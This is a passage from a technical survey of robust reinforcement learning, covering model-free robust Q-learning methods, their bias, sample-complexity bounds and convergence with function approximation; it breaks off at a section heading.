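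Their algorithm, which also combines robust value iteration with an exploration bonus, has regret that grows like $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{vr}}K}$ for total variation, KL and χ² sets, apart from factors in $S$, $A$ and $H$. The KL result also requires a lower limit on the positive transition probabilities. A lower bound on regret of the same order in $C_{\mathrm{vr}}$ and $K$ shows that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the ratio in the worst case. In the hardest problems they construct, $C_{\mathrm{vr}}$ is $4^A$, which is about a million for ten actions.

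He and colleagues confirm the effect on a problem with six states, ten actions and three steps, where they can set the ratio directly. With a fixed number of episodes, the learned policy falls further below the best one as $C_{\mathrm{vr}}$ rises. In another small simulation, they compare robust and ordinary learners as the test environment moves away from the training environment. The ordinary policy's reward drops steeply, and every robust version does better once the perturbation parameter exceeds 0.6.

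## Model-free methods: robust Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning stores only the $SA$ entries of $Q$, whereas a model-based learner stores $S^2A$ transition probabilities. A robust version should keep this memory saving and still converge to the solution of the robust equation for $Q$, even though the learner never samples from the worst-case row of transition probabilities.

### Why one sample is not enough

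For a fixed guess $V$, let $F(P^0)$ be the lowest expected next value over the uncertainty set around the nominal row $P^0$. Without an adversary, $F(P^0)$ is the expected next value under $P^0$, which is linear in $P^0$. A single sampled next state is equivalent to a row with probability 1 on that state, and such rows average to $P^0$. Because $F$ is linear in this case, its values on these rows average to $F(P^0)$, so the ordinary Q-learning target is unbiased.

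With an adversary, $F$ is convex in $P^0$. For the total variation, χ² and KL sets, this follows from the dual forms, each of which is a maximum of expressions that are linear or convex in $P^0$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $F$ over random rows is at least $F$ at the average row, so robust targets computed from one sample are too optimistic on average.

Take next values 10, 6 and 1 with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a total variation radius of 0.1. The true worst-case mean is 6.1. If the learner treats one sampled state as the whole nominal row, the adversary moves a tenth of the probability from that state to the worst one, and the next value becomes 9.1, 5.5 or 1. The average is

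$$0.5\times9.1+0.3\times5.5+0.2\times1=6.4.$$

Under the true transition distribution, the adversary moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst. In the one-sample problem, it moves 0.1 from whichever state was sampled, which has no effect if that state is already the worst.

For KL sets, the one-sample target is not robust. A KL adversary cannot add new next states, so the ball around a single sampled next state contains only that state. *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) shows this from the dual form, in which the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave the ordinary target. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) finds the same for a family of divergences that includes χ². In the example, these targets average 7.0, while the KL worst case at radius 0.1 is 5.4.

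Longer training does not remove this bias, because Q-learning averages its targets and the average converges to their mean, even if that mean is wrong. Like any one-step error, the bias builds up over the horizon. At $\gamma=0.99$, a next value that is 0.3 too high at every state-action pair makes the solution about 30 too high.

Larger batches help. If the learner uses the frequencies in a batch as the nominal row, the average in the total variation example falls to 6.22 with two samples, 6.13 with four and 6.10 with eight. Most of the remedies below get this benefit without drawing a large batch at every update.

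### Contamination sets

One way out is to choose an uncertainty set for which the update is linear in $P^0$. The contamination set with parameter $R$ contains every mixture of the nominal row, with weight $1-R$, and an arbitrary distribution $q$ over states, with weight $R$. The worst $q$ puts everything on the lowest-value state, so the update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma(1-R)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\gamma R\min_{u}\max_{a'}Q(u,a')\Big].$$

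*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) introduced a robust Q-learning algorithm that learns from a single trajectory. One sampled next state $s'$ gives an unbiased target for each update. The algorithm needs the same memory as ordinary Q-learning and converges as fast, up to a constant factor.

In the example with $R=0.1$, the worst-case mean is $0.9\times7+0.1\times1=6.4$, which equals the average of the one-sample total variation targets. The two formulas are identical when $R=\sigma$. A learner that naively uses one-sample total variation targets therefore solves a contamination problem exactly. The adversary in that problem is weaker, because every row in the contamination set lies within total variation distance $R$ of the nominal row.

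The equation also shows that this adversary changes the controller's choices only by shortening its planning horizon. The last term in the bracket is the same for every state and action, so it acts as a constant added to all rewards and does not change which policy is best. Without that term, the equation is an ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$, the discount factor is 0.891 and the horizon is about 9 steps instead of 100.

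Other authors object that the set contains implausible transitions, since the system may jump from any state to the worst state in the whole state space. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that deep-learning methods based on contamination sets had difficulty learning a robust policy, and suggests that such jumps lowered the rewards. Its own method uses a set that excludes these jumps. The contamination set is still used because it is convenient. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that the exact form of the uncertainty set is rarely known in practice.

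### Batches of random size

Liu and colleagues gave the first Q-learning algorithm for KL sets. It removes the bias by a method called multilevel Monte Carlo. Let $F_m$ be the average worst-case value that one gets from a batch of $m$ samples. The true value is the limit of $F_m$, which one can write as a sum of corrections:

$$F_\infty=F_1+(F_2-F_1)+(F_4-F_2)+(F_8-F_4)+\dots$$

In the total variation example, the sum begins $6.4-0.18-0.09-0.02$. For each state-action pair and each update, the algorithm picks one correction at random instead of computing them all, and scales it up to compensate for the ones it skipped.

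1. Draw a level $n$ with probability $p_n=\psi(1-\psi)^n$, for a fixed $\psi$ between 0 and 1.
2. Ask the generative model for $2^{n+1}$ next states.
3. Solve the dual problem three times, with all the samples, with the even-numbered ones and with the odd-numbered ones. Let $\Delta_n$ be the first result minus the average of the other two.
4. Use $V(s'_1)+\Delta_n/p_n$ as the estimate of the worst-case next value, where $s'_1$ is the first sample, and take an ordinary Q-learning step.

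The mean of $\Delta_n$ is $F_{2^{n+1}}-F_{2^n}$, and dividing $\Delta_n$ by $p_n$ makes the expected correction equal to the sum of these differences over all $n$. For KL sets, $V(s'_1)$ has mean $F_1$, so the estimate is unbiased.

The weakness is that the expected number of samples per update, $\sum_n p_n2^{n+1}$, is finite only for $\psi>1/2$. But if sampling error makes $\Delta_n^2$ shrink like $2^{-n}$, the variance of $\Delta_n/p_n$ is finite only for $\psi<1/2$. Liu and colleagues prove convergence for $\psi<1/2$, where the expected number of samples per update is infinite.

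The experiment uses an inventory of at most ten units, with demand uniform between 0 and 10, $\gamma=0.9$ and a KL radius of 1. An order costs 3, each unit left over costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 2. The ordinary policy restocks to eight units when stock falls to two or fewer, while the robust policy restocks to seven when stock falls to four or fewer. Runs with $\psi=0.49$ took about 1,870 rounds and 3.0 million samples on average. Runs with $\psi=0.6$, which is outside the range of the theorem, found the same policy in as many rounds but with 0.8 million samples. In tests where two neighbouring demand levels were more likely than the others, the robust policy had lower costs than the ordinary one when those levels were around 5 to 7, which was the costly case.

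The experiment shows that the method can work, but not that it is sample-efficient. The problem has 66 state-action pairs, so with $\psi=0.49$ the method used about 45,000 samples per pair to learn about a demand distribution with eleven possible values.

*A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) obtained a finite bound for the multilevel method by restricting the radius to be small compared with $p_{\min}$, the smallest positive nominal transition probability. When the worst case depends smoothly on the sampled frequencies, $\Delta_n^2$ shrinks like $4^{-n}$, and any $\psi$ between 1/2 and 3/4 keeps both the cost and the variance finite. This may also be why $\psi=0.6$ did well in the inventory. The bound itself is large:

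$$\frac{SA}{p_{\min}^6\,\sigma^4(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}.$$

Wang, Zou and Wang (2024), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, drop the restriction on the radius and instead cap the level at $N_{\max}$. They set $\psi=1/2$ and draw a single sample with no correction whenever the level exceeds $N_{\max}$. An update then takes $N_{\max}+2$ samples on average. For KL and χ² sets, the corrections up to the cap add up to $F_m$ with $m=2^{N_{\max}+1}$. With $N_{\max}=20$, an average of 22 samples gives an estimate with the same bias as a batch of two million. However, the variance grows in proportion to $N_{\max}$, and about one update in two million draws two million samples.

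The resulting bound is $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ for total variation and χ² sets, where no model-free method had a finite bound before, and $SA/(p_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ for KL sets. (The comparison table in the KL paper by Wang and colleagues prints the KL bound with the first power of $p_{\min}$, but the 2024 theorem has the square.)

The paper's formula needs a small change for total variation. It starts the estimate from $V(s')$ for all three sets, but under total variation the worst case for a one-sample batch is already lower, averaging 6.4 in the example instead of 7.0. The corrections are measured from 6.4, so adding them to 7.0 gives 6.7 instead of the correct 6.1. The estimate must start from $(1-\sigma)V(s')+\sigma\min V$, which requires no extra samples.

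### Fixed batches and variance reduction

A simpler scheme draws a fixed-size batch of samples for one state-action pair, computes the robust update from the batch's next-state frequencies, takes a Q-learning step and discards the batch. Some bias remains, but a large enough batch keeps it below the target accuracy. Memory stays of order $SA$ because the learner keeps only one batch at a time.

*Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) combines batches with variance reduction, a technique from ordinary Q-learning. The learner periodically uses a large batch to estimate the update accurately at a reference function $\bar Q$. It then uses small batches to estimate only the difference between the update at the current $Q$ and the update at $\bar Q$. Using the same samples for both updates cancels most of the noise, and more of it as $Q$ approaches $\bar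 Q$.

For KL sets, the tables by Wang and colleagues list bounds of $SA/(p_{\min}^3(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ for the plain batch method and $SA/(p_{\min}^3(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ with variance reduction. Neither bound contains the radius $\sigma$, which was one aim of the work because earlier bounds grew like $1/\sigma^2$ as $\sigma$ went to zero. Both results again require a small radius.

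All the batch methods, whether the batch size is fixed or random, need a generative model, because a learner following a single trajectory cannot sample several next states on demand from the same state-action pair.

### Learning the multiplier alongside Q

The bias comes from maximising over the multiplier separately for each small sample. If the multiplier is instead a stored number that changes slowly, the rest of the dual expression can be linear in $P^0$, and one sample is again enough for an unbiased estimate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) build their algorithm on this idea in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*.

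A penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of divergence can replace the hard limit on the adversary's divergence. With the hard limit, $\lambda$ is an additional unknown in the dual form, and the learner's gradients are unbounded. Fixing $\lambda$ as a penalty removes this unknown and keeps the gradients bounded on a suitable range. For any given distribution of the starting state, each divergence limit has a penalty that gives the same optimal value, though finding that penalty is a separate problem.

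For the χ² divergence, the penalised worst case is the maximum over one number $\omega$ of the nominal mean of

$$J(\omega;s')=\omega+\lambda-\frac{\big(\max\{\omega+2\lambda-V(s'),0\}\big)^2}{4\lambda}.$$

The learner stores one $\omega$ for each state-action pair and moves it after a sampled next state $s'$ by a small multiple of the derivative,

$$1-\frac{\max\{\omega+2\lambda-V(s'),0\}}{2\lambda}.$$

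The fraction is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the nominal probability of $s'$. At the right $\omega$, these factors average 1 under the nominal distribution, so the new probabilities add up to 1 and the expected update to $\omega$ is zero.

With next values 10, 6 and 1 and $\lambda=10$, the correct $\omega$ is 7. The factors are 0.85, 1.05 and 1.3, and the one-sample values of $J$ are 9.775, 5.975 and 0.1. Their nominal average is 6.7, which exactly equals the penalised worst case. A wrong $\omega$ can only lower the average. For example, $\omega=0$ gives about 5.5. The error of this method is therefore pessimistic, whereas the error from small batches is optimistic.

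With a generative model, Yang and colleagues run many steps on $\omega$ between successive steps on $Q$. For the χ² penalty, their bound is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^7\varepsilon^4}\max\Big\{\frac{1}{\lambda^2(1-\gamma)^4},\,16\lambda^2\Big\}.$$

The fourth power of $\varepsilon$ arises because there are two nested loops, each of which needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. On a single trajectory the algorithm updates $\omega$ and $Q$ together, one step each per transition, with larger steps for $\omega$ so that it keeps up with the changing $Q$. The proof then also needs $J$ to be strongly curved at its maximum, which Yang and colleagues verify for χ². With $\lambda=1/(1-\gamma)$, the error after $t$ transitions is of order

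$$\frac{\max\{t_{\mathrm{mix}},\,(1-\gamma)^{-2}\}}{\mu_{\min}^3(1-\gamma)^3\,t^{1/3}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is again the share of time spent on the rarest pair, and $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$, the mixing time, is roughly the number of steps until the starting point stops mattering. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $t$ means cubing everything, which gives

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}^9(1-\gamma)^9\varepsilon^3}\Big(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^6}+t_{\mathrm{mix}}^3\Big).$$

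The experiments suggest that this bound is very loose. Yang and colleagues use a chain of ten states with two actions and $\gamma=0.9$. Even if all 20 state-action pairs came up equally often, the formula would require more than $10^{26}$ transitions at $\varepsilon=1$, but in the experiments 4 million were enough for clear convergence at the larger values of $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.5$, the strongest adversary they tried, the single-trajectory method did poorly, which they attribute to numerical trouble with the step size. Results also got worse when the policy that generated the data almost never took one of the actions. With a generative model, too few inner steps made $\omega$ inaccurate, which in turn made $Q$ inaccurate. At a million samples, the single-trajectory version had a smaller error than the generative-model version.

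Liang and colleagues keep the hard limit and also learn from a single trajectory. For χ² sets, their dual form is the maximum over $\omega$ of

$$\omega-\sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{P^0}\big[\max\{\omega-V(s'),0\}^2\big]}.$$

The expectation is inside a square root, so one sample gives a biased value even when $\omega$ is right. The algorithm therefore also keeps running averages of the expectations it needs. These averages change fastest, $\omega$ more slowly, and $Q$ slowest, so each quantity is updated while the slower ones stay almost constant. Liang and colleagues prove asymptotic convergence for KL, χ² and related divergences, but give no bound on the number of samples.

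### Redirecting samples past a threshold

In the October 2026 version of their algorithm, Jiao and Li avoid the dual problem by changing the observed next state so that it looks like a sample from the worst row. This works for total variation, where the adversary only moves a probability of $\sigma$ from the highest-value next states to the lowest-value state.

Suppose for now that the learner knows the nominal row. It finds the threshold $\tau$ such that the next state's value exceeds $\tau$ with probability less than $\sigma$ but is at least $\tau$ with probability $\sigma$ or more. If the observed next state has a value below $\tau$, the learner keeps it. If the value is above $\tau$, the learner replaces the state with the lowest-value state. If the value is exactly $\tau$, the learner makes the same replacement at random, with the probability chosen so that the overall probability of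 replacement is $\sigma$.

In the example with $\sigma=0.1$, the threshold is 10, and the learner replaces a state of value 10 with probability $0.1/0.5=0.2$. The next values 10, 6 and 1 then occur with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives the correct mean of 6.1. With $\sigma=0.6$, the threshold is 6, and the learner replaces every state of value 10 and a third of those with value 6, which gives the correct mean of 2.0. The one-sample target failed because it treated every sample alike. The threshold adds the missing information about how the observed state ranks among the possible next states.

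In reality the learner has to estimate the threshold, and a single number would be fragile. A learner that settles on 10.01 redirects nothing, and one that settles on 9.99 redirects half of all samples. The algorithm therefore keeps two thresholds $\tau_L<\tau_R$ around the true one, with estimates $\hat p_L$ and $\hat p_R$ of the probability that the next value exceeds each. It replaces states with values between the two thresholds with probability

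$$p=\frac{\sigma-\hat p_R}{\hat p_L-\hat p_R}.$$

With thresholds at 9.99 and 10.01 the estimates are about 0.5 and 0, so $p$ is again about 0.2.

The learner finds the thresholds by bisection. It starts with an interval from just below 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which contains all possible values. Over the next $N$ visits to the state-action pair, it counts how often the value of the next state exceeds the midpoint. If the share is at least $\sigma$, the midpoint becomes the new $\tau_L$; if it is at most $\sigma$, the midpoint becomes the new $\tau_R$. At $\gamma=0.99$, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.001 takes 17 halvings. Each visit only changes a counter, so the learner doesn't need to store a batch.

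A threshold is correct only for the value function used to estimate it, but $V$ changes as the algorithm learns. Jiao and Li therefore divide the run into $K$ stages and hold the value functions fixed within each. Let $V_k$ be the value function at the end of stage $k$, with $V_{-1}=V_0=0$. In stage $k$, the algorithm does the following after every transition from $(s,a)$ to $s'$.

1. It redirects $s'$ if necessary, according to $V_{k-2}$ and the thresholds that it estimated for $V_{k-2}$ in the previous stage. Call the result $\tilde s$.
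2. It updates the visited entry:
$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta_k)Q(s,a)+\eta_k\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V_{k-2}(\tilde s)\big].$$
3. It uses the original $s'$ once more, to continue the bisection for $V_{k-1}$.

At the end of the stage it computes the replacement probabilities $p$ for the next one and sets $V_k(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$.

Every transition thus serves two purposes, but the algorithm never uses a threshold in the stage that produced it. The target contains $V_{k-2}$ where ordinary Q-learning would have the current $Q$, so $K$ stages make about as much progress as $K/2$ sweeps of robust value iteration. Stage $k$ ends after $(1-\beta)^{K-k}T$ of the $T$ transitions, rounded down, where $\beta=(1-\gamma)/(4\log T)$. The step size is

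$$\eta_k=\frac{8\log T}{\mu_{\min}\beta T_k+8\log T},$$

where $T_k$ is the number of transitions up to the end of stage $k$.

For each state-action pair, the algorithm stores about eleven numbers: the entry of $Q$, the thresholds and probabilities for two stages, and a few counters. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, that is roughly 1.1 million numbers, compared with a billion for a full transition table.

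On a single trajectory, Jiao and Li prove that every entry of $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution with high probability after

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

transitions, up to logarithmic factors. With a generative model, a version that updates all pairs in every round needs

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

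samples. As in the model-based case, a larger radius lowers the requirement because it narrows the range of values. For $\sigma$ up to $1-\gamma$, the bounds equal those for ordinary Q-learning.

The generative-model bound has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the bound for the best model-based method for total variation. Ordinary Q-learning has the same extra factor and cannot avoid it. Jiao and Li conjecture that robust Q-learning, at least in this form, cannot avoid it either. Variance reduction removes the factor in the ordinary problem, but it is not known whether it does so in the robust problem.

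The gap may be wider in practice than this factor suggests, because the model-based bound limits the loss of the learned policy, whereas Jiao and Li's limits the error in $Q$. A greedy policy's loss can be $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the error in $Q$. At $\gamma=0.99$, using Jiao and Li's bound to guarantee a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore takes 40,000 times as many samples as guaranteeing an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in $Q$.

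The algorithm has other limitations that the formula does not show. Its step sizes and the length of its counts depend on $\mu_{\min}$, which a learner on an unknown system would have to guess. The schedule uses more than a third of all transitions in the first stage, where $V_{-1}=0$ and the target is only the immediate reward. The data must also include every state-action pair. If the training environment never reaches some state that the adversary can reach, $\mu_{\min}$ is zero and the bound is infinite, which is consistent with the lower bounds for learning by interaction alone.

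Redirecting past a threshold is also specific to total variation, and Jiao and Li leave an extension to other sets for later work.

### The methods compared

The bounds below omit constant and logarithmic factors. "Trajectory" means a single trajectory under a fixed policy, and the memory column gives the order of magnitude. The last row shows the model-based method of Shi and colleagues for comparison.

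| Method | Uncertainty set | Data | Memory | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* | Contamination | Trajectory | $SA$ | As ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant |
| Liu and colleagues | KL | Generative model | $SA$, plus a batch of unbounded size | No finite bound |
| *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* | KL, small radius | Generative model | $SA$ | $\frac{SA}{p_{\min}^6\sigma^4(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}$ |
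| *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* | KL, small radius | Generative model | $SA$ | $\frac{SA}{p_{\min}^3(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | Total variation, χ² | Generative model | $SA$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | KL | Generative model | $SA$ | $\frac{SA}{p_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}$ |
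| Yang and colleagues, $\lambda=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ | χ² penalty | Generative model | $SA$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^9\varepsilon^4}$ |
| Yang and colleagues, $\lambda=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ | χ² penalty | Trajectory | $SA$ | $\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}^9(1-\gamma)^9\varepsilon^3}\big(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^6}+t_{\mathrm{mix}}^3\big)$ |
| Liang and colleagues | KL, χ² and related | Trajectory | $SA$ | Converges in the limit, no bound |
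| Jiao and Li | Total variation | Generative model | $SA$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Jiao and Li | Total variation | Trajectory | $SA$ | $\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\big(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{1-\gamma}\big)$ |
| Shi and colleagues, model-based | Total variation | Generative model | $S^2A$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\varepsilon^2}$ |

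For total variation with $\gamma=0.99$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formulas give $10^{10}$ samples per pair for the multilevel method with a cut-off, $10^7$ for Jiao and Li's method and $10^5$ for the model-based method. Ordinary Q-learning needs $10^8$ on the non-robust problem. So for total variation, a model-free learner with little memory can do about as well as one could hope, apart from the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

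For KL sets, however, with the same $\gamma$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ and $p_{\min}=0.01$, the radius is too large for the restricted results to apply. The 2024 bound is $10^{14}$ samples per pair, while the best model-based bound is about $6\times10^7$. Much of this gap may be due to the proofs. Wang and colleagues think the analysis behind their sharper model-based bound would carry over to model-free algorithms, but nobody has yet done this.

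### What the convergence proofs establish

The convergence proofs have a common core. Let $\mathcal T$ be the operator on the right-hand side of the robust equation for $Q$, and $Q^*$ its fixed point. When every pair receives an update with step size $\eta$, the error changes by

$$Q_{t+1}-Q^*=(1-\eta)(Q_t-Q^*)+\eta\big[\mathcal TQ_t-\mathcal TQ^*+\text{bias}+\text{noise}\big].$$

Because $\mathcal T$ is a contraction, every entry of $\mathcal TQ_t-\mathcal TQ^*$ is at most $\gamma\|Q_t-Q^*\|_\infty$ in absolute value. Apart from bias and noise, each step therefore multiplies the error by at most $1-\eta(1-\gamma)$. The methods differ in how they control the bias and noise.

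Liu and colleagues' estimator has no bias, and they show that its variance grows no faster than the square of $\|Q_t\|_\infty$. Together with the contraction, these properties satisfy the conditions of a 1994 convergence theorem by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh for ordinary Q-learning. Wang and colleagues use the contraction to show that the iteration converges to the fixed point of the truncated update, and that the distance from this fixed point to $Q^*$ is at most the one-step bias divided by $1-\gamma$.

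Yang and colleagues first prove that the penalised operator is also a contraction with factor $\gamma$, because their whole method depends on this property. They then split the error of each target into noise, the error caused by an imperfect $\omega$, and a remainder that the contraction bounds.

Jiao and Li prove the contraction by comparing worst rows, which change from stage to stage. The worst row for $V_{k-2}$ is at least as good for the controller as the worst row for $V^*$ when both are evaluated at $V^*$, and the reverse holds when both are evaluated at $V_{k-2}$. These two inequalities bound the difference between the worst-case means by the error in $Q$ from two stages earlier, so the initial error decays like $\gamma^{k/2}$.

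These arguments all prove convergence to the solution of the robust Bellman equation, without considering the adversary's memory or whether its choices in different states are linked. The dynamic programming principle (DPP) is the separate property that this solution is also the max-min value of the infinite-horizon problem. It holds for all the sets in the table because they are SA-rectangular, even where a paper defines the robust value with a static adversary.

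Without the DPP, the iteration still converges at the same rate and with the same bounds, but its limit is not the max-min value. In the three-state example with rewards of 1 and −1, robust Q-learning with exact targets would converge to −4.74 in the initial state at $\gamma=0.9$, although choosing the action by a coin toss at every visit guarantees a value of 0 against a Markov adversary. Against a static adversary, a controller with memory can guarantee about 3.84 by tossing the coin once and learning which action is good.

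More data would not reveal the mistake, because the estimates converge and satisfy the robust Bellman equation more and more closely. A convergence check on $Q$ can measure only that.

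## Large and continuous state spaces

The learning methods described so far store a separate number for each state-action pair and update it when that pair occurs. They fail when there are too many states to visit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* gives the example of a drone whose state has three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates. With 100 grid points per coordinate, a table would need entries for $10^{12}$ states.

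The usual remedy is to restrict $Q$ to a family of functions with few parameters, such as $Q_\theta(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a fixed list of features. Each observation then changes the estimates for many similar state-action pairs. But a Bellman update usually produces a function outside the family, so the learner has to replace it with the closest member. With this step added, the update can fail to be a contraction, which the convergence proofs require.

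### Why projection can break convergence

"Closest" normally means having the smallest mean squared error, with each state $s$ weighted by the share of time $d(s)$ that the data spend there. Let $\Pi$ be this projection and $\|\cdot\|_d$ the square root of the weighted mean square. Projection never increases $\|\cdot\|_d$, but it can increase the largest absolute entry. The robust operator $\mathcal T$ shrinks the largest absolute difference between two guesses, but can increase their difference measured in $\|\cdot\|_d$. So $\Pi\mathcal T$ is not guaranteed to be a contraction in either norm.

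This difficulty does not arise in the ordinary problem when the learner evaluates the policy that generated its data. If $d$ is the stationary distribution, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so averaging over next states cannot increase $\|\cdot\|_d$. The ordinary operator then contracts in the same norm in which $\Pi$ is non-expansive. In the robust problem, the next state is drawn from the row the adversary chooses. The adversary's rows produce a long-run distribution different from $d$, and they change with the guess.

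In a small example of this damage, two states each have a single action and no reward, so both have value 0. The learner fits $V=(\theta,2\theta)$, which is exact at $\theta=0$. In the nominal model, the next state is the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, whatever the current state. If the target is $c$ in both states, least squares weighted by these probabilities gives $\theta=1.1c/1.3$. Without an adversary, $c=1.1\gamma\theta$, so each round multiplies $\theta$ by about $0.93\gamma$.

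With a total variation radius of 0.2 or a χ² radius of 4/9, the adversary can raise the second probability to 0.3. If $\theta$ is negative, the second state is worse, and the target becomes $\gamma(0.7\theta+0.3\times2\theta)=1.3\gamma\theta$. Each round multiplies $\theta$ by $1.1\gamma$, or 1.089 at $\gamma=0.99$. The iteration diverges, although $\mathcal T$ is a contraction and the family contains the exact solution.

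Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early condition that rules this out. Let $\hat P$ be the transition probabilities that generate the data. For some $\beta<1$, every $P$ in the uncertainty set must satisfy

$$\gamma P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\le\beta\,\hat P(s'\mid s,\pi(s)).$$

For two value estimates $y$ and $z$, the robust updates in state $s$ differ by at most $\gamma$ times the expected value of $|y-z|$ under some row in the set. By the condition, this is at most $\beta$ times the expected value of $|y-z|$ under $\hat P$. Averaging under $\hat P$ does not increase $\|\cdot\|_d$, so $\Pi\mathcal T$ contracts with factor $\beta$ in this norm.

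The condition is strict, since at $\gamma=0.99$ the adversary may raise a transition's probability by only about 1% of its value in the data. In the example, the adversary triples a probability, which would require $\gamma<1/3$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* reports that the condition can fail for divergence-based sets at every discount factor. This can happen with χ² sets because the adversary can raise a small probability $p$ to $p+\sqrt{\sigma p(1-p)}$, and the ratio of the new probability to $p$ grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero.

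Tamar and colleagues show that the iteration may diverge even if the condition fails at one state whose value the learner stores exactly. The condition does not apply to transitions to terminal states or to function families called averagers, which do not enlarge the largest error. The later paper *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) similarly assumes a suitable discount factor, because it is unclear which weights would make the projected operator contract.

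Because terminal states are exempt, the method can be used to decide when to stop. Tamar and colleagues apply it to an option to sell an asset at a fixed price before a deadline. The adversary picks the probability of an upward price move from a confidence interval estimated from data. On average over 200 experiments, the robust policy's payoffs were higher than the ordinary policy's at the lower percentiles and lower at the higher ones.

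### Linear features and a single trajectory

Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, prove a bound for every $\gamma<1$ without assuming that $\Pi\mathcal T$ contracts. They first deal with the square root in the χ² dual form, which makes one-sample targets biased. For $z\ge0$,

$$\sqrt z=\inf_{u>0}\Big\{\frac{z}{2u}+\frac u2\Big\},$$

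so the worst-case next value is the supremum over $\omega$ and $u>0$ of

$$\mathbb E_{P^0}\Big[\omega-\frac{\sqrt{1+\sigma}}2\Big(\frac{\max\{\omega-V(s'),0\}^2}{u}+u\Big)\Big].$$

The expectation is now outermost, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed $\omega$ and $u$. For next values 10, 6 and 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\sigma=0.1$, the best choice is $\omega\approx17.95$ and $u\approx11.49$. The one-sample estimates are then about 9.04, 5.41 and −1.19, and their probability-weighted average is 5.9, the exact worst-case value.

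Both $\omega$ and $u$ vary with the state and action, so the algorithm fits them as functions of features too. It works in blocks of consecutive transitions:

1. Freeze the current estimate of $Q$.
2. Use $N$ transitions to fit $\omega$ and $u$ by gradient ascent, and average the parameters over these steps.
3. Freeze these functions, and use $K$ transitions to regress the resulting robust targets on the features of $Q$.
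4. Clip the new $Q$ to the range of possible values and start the next block.

The gradients contain $1/u$ and $1/u^2$, so the algorithm keeps $u$ above a floor $\ell$. This lowers the worst-case next value by at most $\sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\ell/2$.

Within a block the target is fixed, so the algorithm solves an ordinary regression problem. Across blocks, the proof uses the contraction of the exact operator in the maximum norm and counts the projection as an error. After $T$ blocks the expected error is at most

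$$\gamma^T\|\hat Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty+\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big[\text{sampling error}+\frac\gamma\mu\Big(\text{error in }\omega,u+\frac{\sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\ell}{2}\Big)+\mathcal E_Q\Big].$$

The number $\mu$ is small if some features are nearly redundant or rarely active in the data. The closure error $\mathcal E_Q$ is the largest gap between the robust update of any function in the family and the clipped projection of that update. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a fixed behaviour policy that visits every state-action pair and under which the influence of the starting point decays geometrically.

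Mandal and colleagues point out that a family can contain $Q^*$ and still have a large closure error. This happens in the two-state example. With $\gamma=0.99$ and clipping at ±100, $\mathcal E_Q$ is at least 35, so the bound exceeds 3,500, although no error can exceed 200. Even with unlimited data in each block, the algorithm would drift from a small negative start to about (−61, −100). The theorem replaces a condition on the adversary with the requirement that the function family nearly contain the updates of all its members.

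### The cost of the floor

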